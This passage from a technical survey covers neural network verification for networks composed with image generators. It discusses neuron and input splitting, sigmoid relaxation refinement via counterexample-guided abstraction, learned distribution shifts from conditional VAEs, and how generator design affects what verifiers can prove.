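None of these networks contains an image generator. Complete clipping works neuron by neuron, so a verifier could apply it to only some of the neurons in a decoder with tens of thousands of ReLUs. Relaxed clipping works on the latent box, and there is no obvious reason it should work less well with such a decoder.

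### Splitting neurons

Neuron splitting keeps the latent box whole and splits one unstable ReLU into two cases. In one case its input y is at most 0 and it outputs 0, and in the other y is at least 0 and it outputs y. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the method is complete.

But the split alone may not improve the bound. Suppose we split the first ReLU in the one-latent example. In the part where z ≤ 0, it outputs 0. The second ReLU keeps its old limits of −1 and 1, and with a slope of 0 the bound is m ≥ 0.1 − 0.5z. Its minimum over the box is −0.4, at z = 1, which is outside this part. Linear bound propagation treats each neuron separately and has no way to include the condition z ≤ 0 (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

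β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier. Since z ≤ 0 in this part, βz is at most 0 for any β ≥ 0, and therefore

m ≥ m + βz ≥ 0.1 − 0.5z + βz.

With β = 0.5, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.1. In the other part, the verifier subtracts βz instead and gets 0.1 again. It searches for the best β and slopes together by gradient steps.

Choosing a neuron to split is harder than choosing a latent coordinate. Trial splits need passes in proportion to the number of choices, and *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that this is too slow for ReLUs because they usually far outnumber the inputs. Geng and colleagues' networks have about 31,000 ReLUs and two to four inputs. Bunel and colleagues instead use a rough formula to estimate, for all ReLUs at once, the improvement from splitting each one. *Lookahead Branching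 for Neural Network Verification* (2026) names a later rule, FSB, as the best one now available in α,β-CROWN.

The argument against input splitting for images doesn't apply to a generator with two latent coordinates. Both *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) reject input splitting for images because the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Neuron splitting is the standard choice for pixel-distance specifications.

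### Splitting a sigmoid

A sigmoid has no corner, so the verifier also has to decide where to split its input range. In GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles activations other than ReLU, Shi and colleagues choose the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Searching for this point during verification would be slow, so they compute the best points beforehand and store them in a table for a grid of possible limits l and u. Building the table takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, and the verifier can reuse it for every image.

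For a pixel whose sigmoid input runs from 0 to 8, from mid-grey to almost pure white, the area between the two bounding lines is 1.86 without a cut. Cutting in the middle, at 4, reduces the area to 0.59, most of it to the left of the cut because the curve is nearly flat beyond 4. Cutting at about 2.6 instead reduces the total to 0.34.

To choose which neuron to split, Shi and colleagues estimate the bound that splitting each candidate would give. They recompute the bound only back to the neuron's input, then substitute a linear function of the network's input that they stored during the first pass. Older rules drop the terms that this function replaces. In a composed network, each stored function would have only one coefficient per latent coordinate, so the functions would take little memory.

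The GenBaB tests used CIFAR-10 classifiers with pixel changes of up to 1/255, and only images that basic linear bounds had failed to verify and an attack had failed to refute. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN verified 28 of 100 images without splitting and 58 with GenBaB in up to 300 seconds. The number rose from 25 to 49 for tanh and from 4 to 60 for a sine activation, but only from 6 to 10 on a larger tanh network. Most of the gain on the sigmoid network came from choosing better neurons to split. Splitting in the middle with an older rule for choosing neurons verified 34 images, the new rule raised this to 57, and the table of cutting points added one more.

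These sigmoids are in hidden layers of a few hundred neurons. In a generator's output layer, splitting one sigmoid tightens the bounds on a single pixel, but cutting the latent box along one coordinate narrows the input range of every sigmoid that depends on it. Splitting pixel sigmoids therefore seems most useful near the end of a search, when a few pixels account for most of the remaining error. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that extra segments on every pixel usually did not help.

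### Choosing a split for a composed network

Whether splitting the latent box helps depends mainly on how many latent coordinates matter compared with how many neurons do. After splitting the box, a verifier usually recomputes the limits of every neuron, which tightens thousands of relaxations at once. After splitting a neuron, it usually keeps the old limits for all the others, because recomputing them takes too long. In an example with three hidden layers from Zhou and colleagues, a full recomputation took 10 seconds per part, while re-evaluating stored linear functions over a clipped box took 0.3 seconds.

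Splitting the latent box should work better than splitting neurons when there are two to four latent coordinates and the box is wide enough to make thousands of ReLUs unstable. Neuron splitting should work better when there are many coordinates and the box is narrow enough to leave only a few dozen ReLUs unstable, because its worst case depends on the number of unstable neurons, not on d. For sizes in between, such as Wu and colleagues' eight coordinates, either could do better. None of the studies above ran both kinds of split on the same generator and classifier, so these predictions are based on how the methods work and on tests on other networks.

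The effect of splitting a neuron also depends on its layer. The input of a neuron in the decoder's first layer is an exact linear function of z, so splitting that neuron cuts the latent box along a slanted plane where the generator bends. Ordinary cuts along single coordinates may need many steps to approximate that plane. In deeper layers the boundary is curved, and the bounds give only a linear condition that contains it. Zhou and colleagues use these conditions in their clipping step, so a neuron split can also shrink the input box. Adding complete clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proved cases from 119 to 126 on one set of large image classifiers and from 135 to 140 on another.

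A verifier can use both input splits and neuron splits. α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list as the winner of the 2026 competition, includes input splitting, β-CROWN's neuron splits and GenBaB. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for finding the states from which a controlled system reaches a target, scores input and neuron splits at each step. If an input dimension has the highest score, it halves the box along that dimension. Otherwise it splits several neurons together. Splitting p neurons into low, middle and high ranges would normally make 3^p parts, but BernBRS splits each neuron only where all the earlier ones are in their middle range, which makes at most 2p + 1 parts. For three neurons, that is seven parts instead of 27.

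## How does counterexample-guided refinement certify against a learned distribution shift?

When a proof attempt fails, a solver can often return a set of values for all the neurons that satisfies every relaxed constraint but still gives a negative margin. Counterexample-guided refinement, or CEGAR, uses those values to choose which relaxations to tighten. Wu and colleagues built such a method in 2022 for composed networks whose generators end in sigmoids. Its guarantee covers the images that a trained generator can produce, so its value depends on how the generator learned them.

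### Learning a shift from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter jointly train the three networks of a conditional VAE on pairs of a clean image x and an altered version x̃. The encoder receives both images and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each latent coordinate, which describe a small region of latent vectors for the change from x to x̃. The prior network receives only x and returns the μ(x) and σ(x) that appear in S(x). The decoder receives x and a latent vector drawn from the encoder's region, and is trained to reproduce x̃.

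Training minimises

½ · (squared error of the reproduction) + KL(encoder's region, prior network's region).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are the same. Without this term, the encoder could store each change anywhere in the latent space. A verifier given a new photograph has only μ(x) and σ(x), with no altered version to encode, so the changes must be stored where the prior network can predict them from the clean image alone.

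Wu and colleagues made their image pairs with a program that alters MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by a random amount. For MNIST, the shear strength ran from 0.2 to 1.0 and the rotation from −60 to 60 degrees. The shear range excludes 0, so the latent box describes variations around a typical shear and need not contain the clean digit. Their fog is also simulated, so "real-world" in the paper's title refers to the kind of change, not the source of the images. Wong and Kolter's training data included real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions.

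Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained conditional VAE captures the real changes. Suppose the average squared error over the encoder's region is at most D, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution in the latent space. Then some latent vector within radius

Br + √(ΣKᵢ)

of the prior network's centre, measured in units of σ(x), decodes to an image whose squared error from x̃ is at most D/(1 − α). Here ½ΣKᵢ bounds the KL divergence, and B is a constant that approaches 1 as the Kᵢ approach 0. The core of the proof is short. If every vector in the ball had an error above D/(1 − α), the ball's share alone would push the average above D.

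This guarantee is useful only for large sets. With eight latent coordinates, a ball that holds half the distribution has radius 2.7, and the theorem allows an error of 2D. Wu and colleagues certify boxes with δ of 0.5 or less. The largest of these holds only about one part in 2,200 of the distribution, so the same argument would allow an error of 2,200D.

The theorem is loose even at the radii that Wong and Kolter use. They report a KL divergence of 69.3 for their model of twelve corruptions on CIFAR-10. The Kᵢ then add up to at least 138.6, so √(ΣKᵢ) alone is at least 11.8, which is more than the largest radius (10.2) at which they test classifiers. Wu and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of only 0.01 in training, which usually makes images sharper but the divergence larger. Measured errors are better evidence here than the theorem. Wong and Kolter searched the learned sets for the closest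 match to each real altered image, and found mean errors of 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for the lighting changes.

### Abstract, prove, refine

CEGAR is an older technique, which Clarke and others presented in 2000 for checking models of hardware and software. Wu and colleagues adapt it to S-shaped activations as a loop of three steps:

1. Abstract. Replace every sigmoid by a relaxation, which at the start is the pair of lines that linear bound propagation uses. Leave the affine layers and the ReLUs exact.
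2. Prove. Give the relaxed network to a verifier that can handle ReLUs exactly, in their case Marabou. It either proves the property or returns an assignment, which is a number for each latent coordinate, each neuron's input and output, and each score, with another class scoring at least as high as the correct one.
3. Refine. For every sigmoid, compare the output in the assignment with the true sigmoid of the input. If they all agree, the assignment is a real run of the composed network and its latent vector refutes the property. Otherwise, add bounds that the real sigmoids obey and the assignment violates, and return to step 2.

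The loop is sound because the relaxed network includes every real run. Each real run satisfies the affine layers, the ReLUs, the first pair of lines and every bound added later. So if no behaviour of the relaxed network violates the property, no real run does either. This assumes that Marabou is correct and that the limits l and u on each sigmoid's input hold over the whole latent box. Since the ReLUs are exact, any error in a spurious counterexample must come from the sigmoids.

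Wu and colleagues also prove that each refinement removes the current spurious counterexample. This doesn't guarantee that the loop ends, because the solver may return another assignment very close to the last one. In the experiments, a time limit stops the loop.

### One step on one pixel

If a pixel's sigmoid input v lies between −2 and 2, the lower line of the first relaxation has height 0.677 at v = 1. If the solver returns v = 1 with a pixel value of 0.68, that point satisfies the relaxation, but no generated image has that pixel value at that input, because σ(1) = 0.731.

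No straight line can remove the point without also removing part of the sigmoid. At v = 1, the lower line is already the bottom edge of the smallest convex region that contains the curve. Wu and colleagues therefore add a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve. For a spurious point (p, q), the bound is

h(v) = σ(p) + β(v − p) for v ≤ p, and σ(p) + γ(v − p) for v > p.

If q lies below the curve, the new constraint requires the pixel to be at least h(v). The point (p, q) always violates this constraint, because h(p) = σ(p) and q is smaller than σ(p). If q lies above the curve, the constraint requires the pixel to be at most h(v), and the slopes come from a mirrored version of the same rule.

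The slopes must keep h below the sigmoid on the whole interval. Wu and colleagues give a formula for each position of the interval and the point. Here s is the smaller of the sigmoid's slopes at l and u.

| Position | β, left of p | γ, right of p |
|---|---|---|
| l < 0 < u, p < 0 | slope of the curve at p | s |
| l < 0 < u, p = 0 | slope of the curve at p | chord from p to u |
| l < 0 < u, p > 0 | slope of the line from p to the point (0, σ(l) + s·\|l\|) | chord from p to u |
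| Interval right of 0 | chord from l to p | chord from p to u |
| Interval left of 0 | slope of the curve at p | slope of the curve at p |

The example falls in the third row. The curve has slope 0.105 at both ends, so the line goes from (1, 0.731) to (0, 0.119 + 0.105 × 2) = (0, 0.329), and β = 0.402. The chord from 1 to 2 gives γ = 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150. The new constraint is therefore

pixel ≥ 0.731 + 0.402(v − 1) for v ≤ 1, and pixel ≥ 0.731 + 0.150(v − 1) for v > 1.

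At v = 1, the new bound closes the whole gap of 0.054 between the old line and the curve. At v = 1.5, it narrows the gap from 0.039 to 0.012. For v < 0.73, the new bound lies below the old line and adds nothing, but the old line still applies because refinement only adds constraints.

The slope in the third row is valid but not the tightest. In the example, a search gives a best slope of β = 0.236, and the new bound would then improve on the old line from v = −0.72 upwards. Wu and colleagues mention that a search could improve this slope and the γ in the first row, but they use the formulas.

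The third row of the preprint's table has the curve's slope at l where the proof uses s. The two agree when |l| is at least u, as in the example, but otherwise the table can be wrong. With l = −1, u = 5 and p = 4, it gives a bound of 0.336 at v = −1, where the sigmoid is only 0.269. This would exclude real images, so an implementation has to follow the proof.

In every row but the last, β is larger than γ, so the region above h is not convex. The solver must branch on whether v lies left or right of p, much as it branches on whether a ReLU is active. Each added bound can therefore double the number of cases. In the last row, h is a single tangent, so the solver does not need to branch.

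An appendix shows how to write h with a leaky ReLU, an activation that multiplies negative inputs by a constant and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the example, h(v) is 0.731 plus 0.150 times a leaky ReLU of v − 1 with constant β/γ = 2.68. Verifiers that support leaky ReLUs could then treat the refined relaxation as an ordinary network with a few extra bounded inputs. Wu and colleagues did not try this.

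### How many bounds to add at a time

Adding a single bound is enough to remove the current counterexample, but the solver would then need many rounds. Adding a bound for every mismatched sigmoid might introduce hundreds of new case distinctions at once. Wu and colleagues allow at most m new bounds in the first round and multiply the limit by k in each later round. With m = 30 and k = 2, the first three limits are 30, 60 and 120. The algorithm goes through the sigmoids in turn and stops at the limit, without ranking them by how far off they are or how much they affect the margin.

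They tested m = 10, 30 and 50 with k = 1.5 and 2 on ten images for one digit pair and ten for one CIFAR-10 pair. Only m = 30 with k = 2 solved all twenty. With k = 1.5, raising m from 10 to 50 cut the average number of rounds from 2.1 to 0.9, but it also cut the number of digit images solved from ten to seven because the solver had more cases to handle. The test is weak evidence for choosing m = 30 and k = 2 because it used the largest δ proven for each image. If those values came from runs with that setting, as seems likely, it was almost bound to solve everything.

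The comparison with adding pieces to every sigmoid at the start is more convincing. Giving each of the 784 sigmoids a two-segment upper bound and a two-segment lower bound creates 1,568 bounds before the solver begins, compared with at most 30 after the first round of refinement. Across the six digit pairs, refinement certified an average δ 8 to 19 per cent larger than using two segments everywhere did.

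### What the method certified in 2022

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues used the first 100 correctly classified test images for each pair of generator and classifier. They raised δ from 0 in steps of 0.02, with 20 minutes per query, and recorded the largest value at which each method could prove robustness. The first method uses only linear bounds. The second keeps the same two lines for each sigmoid and lets Marabou split the ReLUs, and the third adds refinement. All ran on CPUs with eight threads. The table gives the average δ for shear on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the first column gives the number of ReLUs in the generator and in the classifier. For CIFAR-10, it gives the size of the generator's filters and the stride of the classifier's first layer. A smaller stride means a larger classifier.

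| Generator, classifier | Linear bounds | With ReLU splitting | With refinement | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 200, 64 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 1.5 |
| MNIST: 400, 64 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 1.0 |
| MNIST: 200, 96 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.150 | 1.2 |
| MNIST: 400, 96 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.8 |
| MNIST: 200, 192 | 0.099 | 0.135 | 0.146 | 1.0 |
| MNIST: 400, 192 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.6 |
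| CIFAR-10: 1×1, stride 3 | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10: 3×3, stride 3 | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.194 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10: 1×1, stride 2 | 0.176 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10: 3×3, stride 2 | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 3.3 |

Refinement gave the largest average on every pair. Its gain over ReLU splitting alone was between 0.006 and 0.018, or about 5 to 13 per cent, which is less than one step of the search. ReLU splitting gained more over plain linear bounds, between 0.026 and 0.066. Refinement also took longer. On the first digit pair, it raised the average time at the largest proven δ from 8 to 84 seconds, though the two times are for different values of δ.

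Few pixels needed extra bounds. On the digit pairs, the proofs took between 0.6 and 1.5 rounds on average, and two rounds add at most 90 bounds for 784 pixels. Where the average was 0.6, at least 40 per cent of the images needed no refinement at the largest δ. The published averages don't show whether the search for those images stopped because a slightly larger δ had a real counterexample or because time ran out, so we can't tell how far the certified values lie below the true ones.

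Wu and colleagues then fixed δ and counted how many of 100 images they could certify within 20 minutes under ten shifts. They used the largest digit pair from the table above and the last CIFAR-10 pair.

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
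| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

On the digits, certification works much less well for changes that move strokes than for changes that only alter their shade. The number of images certified against shear falls from 76 to 4 when δ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, while the number for brightness hardly changes. Part of this difference may be real, since a strongly sheared 7 can look like another digit. Part may come from loose bounds, because moving a stroke takes some pixels from black to white, and the sigmoid relaxations are widest there. The counts don't distinguish these causes, because an uncounted image may be either refuted or unsettled. Wu and colleagues suggest using such a table to find the changes that a network handles worst.

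### Classifiers with sigmoids inside

Refinement made the largest difference on networks without a generator. These four networks classified digits, had sigmoids in their hidden layers, and were checked against small pixel changes. Wu and colleagues started from PRIMA instead of the plain lines, because PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons together. They allowed 30 minutes per image, with 99 images to verify for each network.

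| Network | PRIMA | PRIMA with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 52 | 65 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 57 | 96 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 65 | 75 |
| Small convolutional | 56 | 63 |

On the nine-layer network, the average time per verified image rose from 136 to 324 seconds, and the method verified nearly every image. Errors in early sigmoid layers grow as they pass through later ones, so removing a few of those errors can have a large effect. In a composed network with a ReLU classifier, the sigmoids occupy a single layer, and the solver already treats the ReLUs after it exactly. This difference may explain the smaller gains on the composed network, though Wu and colleagues don't test this.

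PRIMA with refinement proved only one of the six sigmoid problems from the 2021 competition that α,β-CROWN had left open.

### Training against the shift

In a last experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the largest digit classifier in four ways and certified each version against shear on 500 images it classified correctly. Ordinary training minimises the average error on clean digits. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label equally well in different environments. Adversarial training uses worst-case pixel changes of up to 0.3. Model-based augmentation uses altered images from a generator and takes ten steps of gradient ascent to find difficult ones.

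| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, sheared by the generator | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| Invariant risk | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial, pixels | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| Model-based augmentation | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Model-based augmentation did best on both measures, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The comparison is partly circular, since the classifier is both trained and tested on generated images. The result shows that training can make a network easier to certify against a given learned set, but not how the network would do on sheared digits that the generator can't produce.

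Wu and colleagues also conclude from the middle rows that accuracy on samples is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. Invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training give nearly the same accuracy on sheared digits, but at δ = 0.1 the certified shares are 37.0 and 73.8 per cent respectively. Some of that gap may come from looser bounds for one network than for the other.

The ordinary classifier's 62.4 per cent is also well below the 76 of 100 in the earlier count, even though the shift, δ and architecture are the same. The image samples differ, and the classifiers may have been separate training runs. This difference of almost 14 points is a reason not to read much into a ten-point gap between two rows.

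Wong and Kolter found a similar benefit in 2020, though they measured it with attacks rather than proofs. On CIFAR-10 corruptions with a latent radius of 3.9, a classifier with standard training was correct on 17.8 per cent of test images under attack. Training on the corrupted images raised this to 37.2 per cent, and adversarial training over the learned set raised it to 66.1 per cent.

### What a counterexample can and cannot reveal

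When the loop ends with a real counterexample, somebody can inspect the decoded image. If the image is recognisable, the classifier needs repair, perhaps with the kind of training just described; otherwise, the generator does. Wu and colleagues compare this to industrial practice, where verification teams keep adjusting specifications together with product teams. Changing either network invalidates the earlier proofs, so the verifier has to run again after each repair.

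Inspecting counterexamples in this way can only show images that the generator produces and shouldn't. If the generator leaves out images it should produce, such as thick fog, the property becomes easier to prove and no counterexample reveals the omission. Finding such gaps requires a separate test against real altered images, such as Wong and Kolter's search for the closest match.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their classifiers are much smaller than popular networks such as ResNet, because the solver inside the loop can't handle larger ones. The conditions of Wong and Kolter's theorems may not hold in practice, so they want people to check the learned shifts as well as the counterexamples. Pairs can be expensive to collect when each pair must show, for example, the same street at different times of day.

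### Later uses of counterexamples

The refinement method became part of the Marabou verifier. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a CEGAR mode that supports sigmoid and tanh and can be extended to other activations. It reports that Marabou came second overall in the 2023 verification competition and scored highest among the tools that run on CPUs. When Marabou divides a problem among parallel workers, by default it cuts the input box if there are at most ten inputs, and otherwise it splits piecewise-linear activations such as ReLUs. Once the photograph is fixed, a generator with eight latent coordinates has few enough inputs for Marabou to cut the input box by default. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the 2022 work again.

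Since then, others have used spurious counterexamples to choose splits inside branch and bound. GenBaB, the main competing method for sigmoids, instead estimates how much each split would improve the bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) considers properties that relate several runs of a network. When a counterexample is spurious, its method splits on the sign of a difference between neuron values in two runs. The counterexample only triggers the split, and a separate rule chooses the neuron.

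A closer relative of the 2022 method is the work of Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. They use the counterexample to pick which ReLU to split. As the counterexample, they take the corner of the input box where the final linear bound on the margin is smallest. This takes almost no extra computation and runs in parallel on a GPU, while the solver in the 2022 method has to search for its assignment. They evaluate the real network at that corner. If the margin there is negative, they have refuted the property. If not, they score each unstable ReLU by

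|A| × (height of the upper line − true ReLU value),

where A is the neuron's coefficient in the bound and both heights are taken at the counterexample. Neurons with a positive coefficient score 0, because their error comes from the lower line, whose slope the verifier can already adjust.

Their example has two neurons with coefficients of equal size. The input of neuron A ranges from −2 to 18 and that of neuron B from −4 to 4. At the counterexample, A's input is 8, where the upper line is at 9 and the error is 1. B's input is 0, where the upper line is at 2 and the error is 2. Splitting by score therefore selects B, whereas a rule based on width would select A.

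They added the rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with Bunel and colleagues' quick formula, BaBSR, and with FSB, which tries out promising splits before choosing one. They tested ReLU classifiers under pixel changes. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time in seconds.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample score | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
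| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

Li and colleagues describe a significant reduction in search, but the means support this on only two of the four networks. On the Wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93 per cent of the problems and much slower on a few. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was the fastest on three. To test how much the counterexample itself contributes, Li and colleagues measured the errors at the centre of the input box instead of at the counterexample. This raised the mean number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide network, but only from 8 to 11 on the Deep one.

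The rule has not been tried on a composed network, and it could fail on a latent box with few coordinates. With one latent coordinate, the counterexample is always an end of the box. Every ReLU in the decoder's first layer then has its input at l or u, where the upper line meets the ReLU, so the error is 0. In the earlier example with two pixels that are never lit together, all three ReLUs score 0, although the upper lines of the two decoder neurons are too high by 0.5 at z = 0. Splitting either decoder neuron would complete the proof, but the rule gives no reason to choose one. With more coordinates, a corner rarely puts every neuron's input at an extreme, so the problem should ease.

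## How does the choice of generator change what can be proved?

The generator in a composed network only defines which images a proof covers, so researchers can redesign it until a verifier can bound it. A generator with more layers and more latent coordinates can reproduce more of what a camera records, but it adds more relaxation error before the first layer of the classifier or controller. Akinwande and colleagues could not verify a system containing a colour generator with 3.86 million parameters and attention layers, because the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU. A generator that draws one fixed picture for each physical state is easy to bound, but the proof then covers only that one picture of each state.

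### Distilling a convolutional GAN

Katz and colleagues' aircraft generator started as a conditional GAN. In a GAN, the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Here, both networks also receive the state. The two latent numbers were meant to capture what the state doesn't specify, mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is and therefore whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

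This first generator was convolutional, with 2.76 million parameters. Most verification tools in 2021 accepted only fully connected networks with piecewise linear activations, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to replace it, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each and about 232,000 parameters.

They tried two ways of training it. Training the small network as a GAN, against the discriminator from the first round, led to mode collapse, in which a generator learns a few images that fool the discriminator and ignores the rest. It drew only the stretches of runway between dashes. A proof over that generator would not have covered the controller's behaviour with a dash in view. The other way was to copy the large generator by minimising the average of

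‖G_large(z, s) − G_small(z, s)‖₁ − λ·D(G_small(z, s), s)

over random latent vectors z and states s. The first term adds up the absolute pixel differences between the two images. D is the discriminator's estimate that the image is real, with a small weight λ of 0.007. Copying doesn't run out of training data, because the large generator can produce a target image for any z and s.

Katz and colleagues compared the two small generators by using a verifier to find the closest image each could produce to every training image. The copy's images were closer overall. Its worst match had a runway edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the collapsed generator's worst match was missing large parts of a dash.

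Distillation seems to have lost little accuracy. Akinwande and colleagues later measured a root mean square pixel error of 0.0407 for the small generator and 0.0414 for the large one on 1,002 held-out frames. The comparison favors the small generator, though, because they retrained the large one without those frames, while the GAN that the small one copied had trained on them. The images are also only 8 by 16 pixels, and a fully connected copy might do worse on larger ones. Such copies are less necessary now that verifiers can bound transposed convolutions directly.

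### Removing the latent vector

Geng and colleagues keep the convolutional decoder and remove the latent vector, so the decoder's only input is the physical state. They train it on pairs of a state and a camera image I by minimising

L = (1/HW)·Σ w_ij(Î_ij − I_ij)² + λ·(C(Î) − C(I))².

Here Î is the decoded image, H and W are its height and width in pixels, and C is the controller. The weights w_ij depend on how much each pixel affects the controller's action, and pixels with little effect get a low weight. To measure the effect, Geng and colleagues cover one small patch of the image at a time and record how much the action changes. A pixel's score is the average change over all the patches that cover it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image. They reason that a decoder with two inputs can't reproduce every background pixel and doesn't need to.

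The second term penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the decoded and the real image. Without it, the average action error on MountainCar was 0.248, although the images matched well. With λ = 0.1, the action error fell to 0.018. Setting λ to 100 hardly improved the actions further and made the image error 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without the term. Both terms tie the decoder to one controller, so a new controller would need a newly trained decoder.

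For comparison, Geng and colleagues trained a conditional GAN with two latent numbers for each task and verified it with the same forward+backward bounds on the same ten starting boxes. The table's widths are measured as in the earlier comparison of bounding methods. Drift is the average difference between trajectories simulated with real and with generated images, as a percentage of the state's range.

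| Task | Width, GAN | Width, no latent | Action error, GAN | Action error, no latent | Drift, GAN | Drift, no latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 0.0641 | 0.0136 | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| MountainCar | 0.322 | 0.173 | 0.3109 | 0.0184 | 3.52% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.0201 | 0.0125 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Braking | 1.832 | 0.477 | 0.1226 | 0.0254 | 5.26% | 4.45% |

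The widths without a latent vector are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the GAN's. The GAN's bounds stay wide because its latent box keeps its full size however small the box of states becomes. On CartPole, the GAN's width averaged 0.963, with a standard deviation of only 0.038, although some starting boxes were ten times as wide as others. On Pendulum, the GAN's width equals, to three decimals, the width from interval bounds on the latent-free decoder. The bounds on the controller's action had probably grown to nearly its whole range in both cases, so the ratio of 1.9 may understate the difference.

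The smaller ratios are also uncertain. For the latent-free decoder on the braking task, the paper gives a width of 0.477 in this comparison and 0.624 in its comparison of bounding methods. Both widths are apparently for the same boxes and the same kind of bounds.

Geng and colleagues also tested the latent-free decoder without the control term. Its width on CartPole was 0.015, so the control term explains almost none of the narrowing. Removing the latent vector is the likely cause, but the training method also changed, from training against a discriminator to comparing the output directly with real images. The results also don't separate the real variety of the GAN's images from looseness in the bounds. Splitting the latent box would reduce that looseness. Katz and colleagues did this and bounded the controller's steering command to within 0.0001 for each cell of states.

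The benchmarks also suit a decoder without a latent vector. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function from state to image, and in three of the four tasks a simple simulator draws the image from the state. A latent vector has no real variation to represent there, so any variation it adds is error.

Akinwande and colleagues object that a decoder of this kind has no variation to bound. On the runway, if half of the real frames at one state have a white dash at some pixel, with value 0.9, and half have dark tarmac, with value 0.3, the squared error is smallest when the decoder outputs 0.6. This is a half-faded dash that appears in none of the real frames. The control term has the same weakness, because it pulls the action on the decoded image towards the average of the actions on the real ones. If the controller steers too far left with a dash in view and too far right without one,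 it may choose a safe action in between on the decoded image. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep a latent vector but let each coordinate stand for a measurable condition. In their colour model for emergency braking, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The decoder first builds a stack of feature maps from the state s alone:

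h₀ = reshape(W₀s + b₀), and h_k = ReLU(BN_k(ConvT_k(h_{k−1}))) for k = 1 to L.

ConvT is a transposed convolution and BN is batch normalisation. They chose batch over layer normalisation because linear bounds handle it exactly. The latents z then rescale and shift each channel, an operation called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z), with γ and β affine in z.

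The decoder applies it twice, with separate weights, to produce the image:

g(s, z) = tanh(FiLM(Conv(FiLM(h_L; z)); z)).

The order of these steps helps the verifier because every ReLU comes before the latents enter. If the state is fixed and only the sun moves, the decoder's ReLU outputs stay constant, and each pixel's value before the tanh is a quadratic function of the sun's altitude. In a GAN, the noise enters at the first layer and can make ReLUs unstable throughout the network. The verifier must still relax the FiLM products and the tanh, and some ReLUs are still unstable when the state varies over a range.

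The design also limits what the latents can do. At a fixed state, the last feature map consists of eight fixed patterns, and z can only change how strongly each one shows and how bright the whole image is, so it can't move anything. The generator could show a shadow lengthening as the sun sinks only by fading between those patterns. Akinwande and colleagues want this restriction because the state then determines the scene's geometry and the latents affect only its appearance.

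They train on simulated images for which they know both the state and the sun's altitude. The loss is the average absolute pixel difference plus 1 − SSIM. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. The model learns from images alone, so it doesn't depend on one controller, unlike the decoder of Geng and colleagues. Training it on real photographs would require a measurement of the relevant condition for each one.

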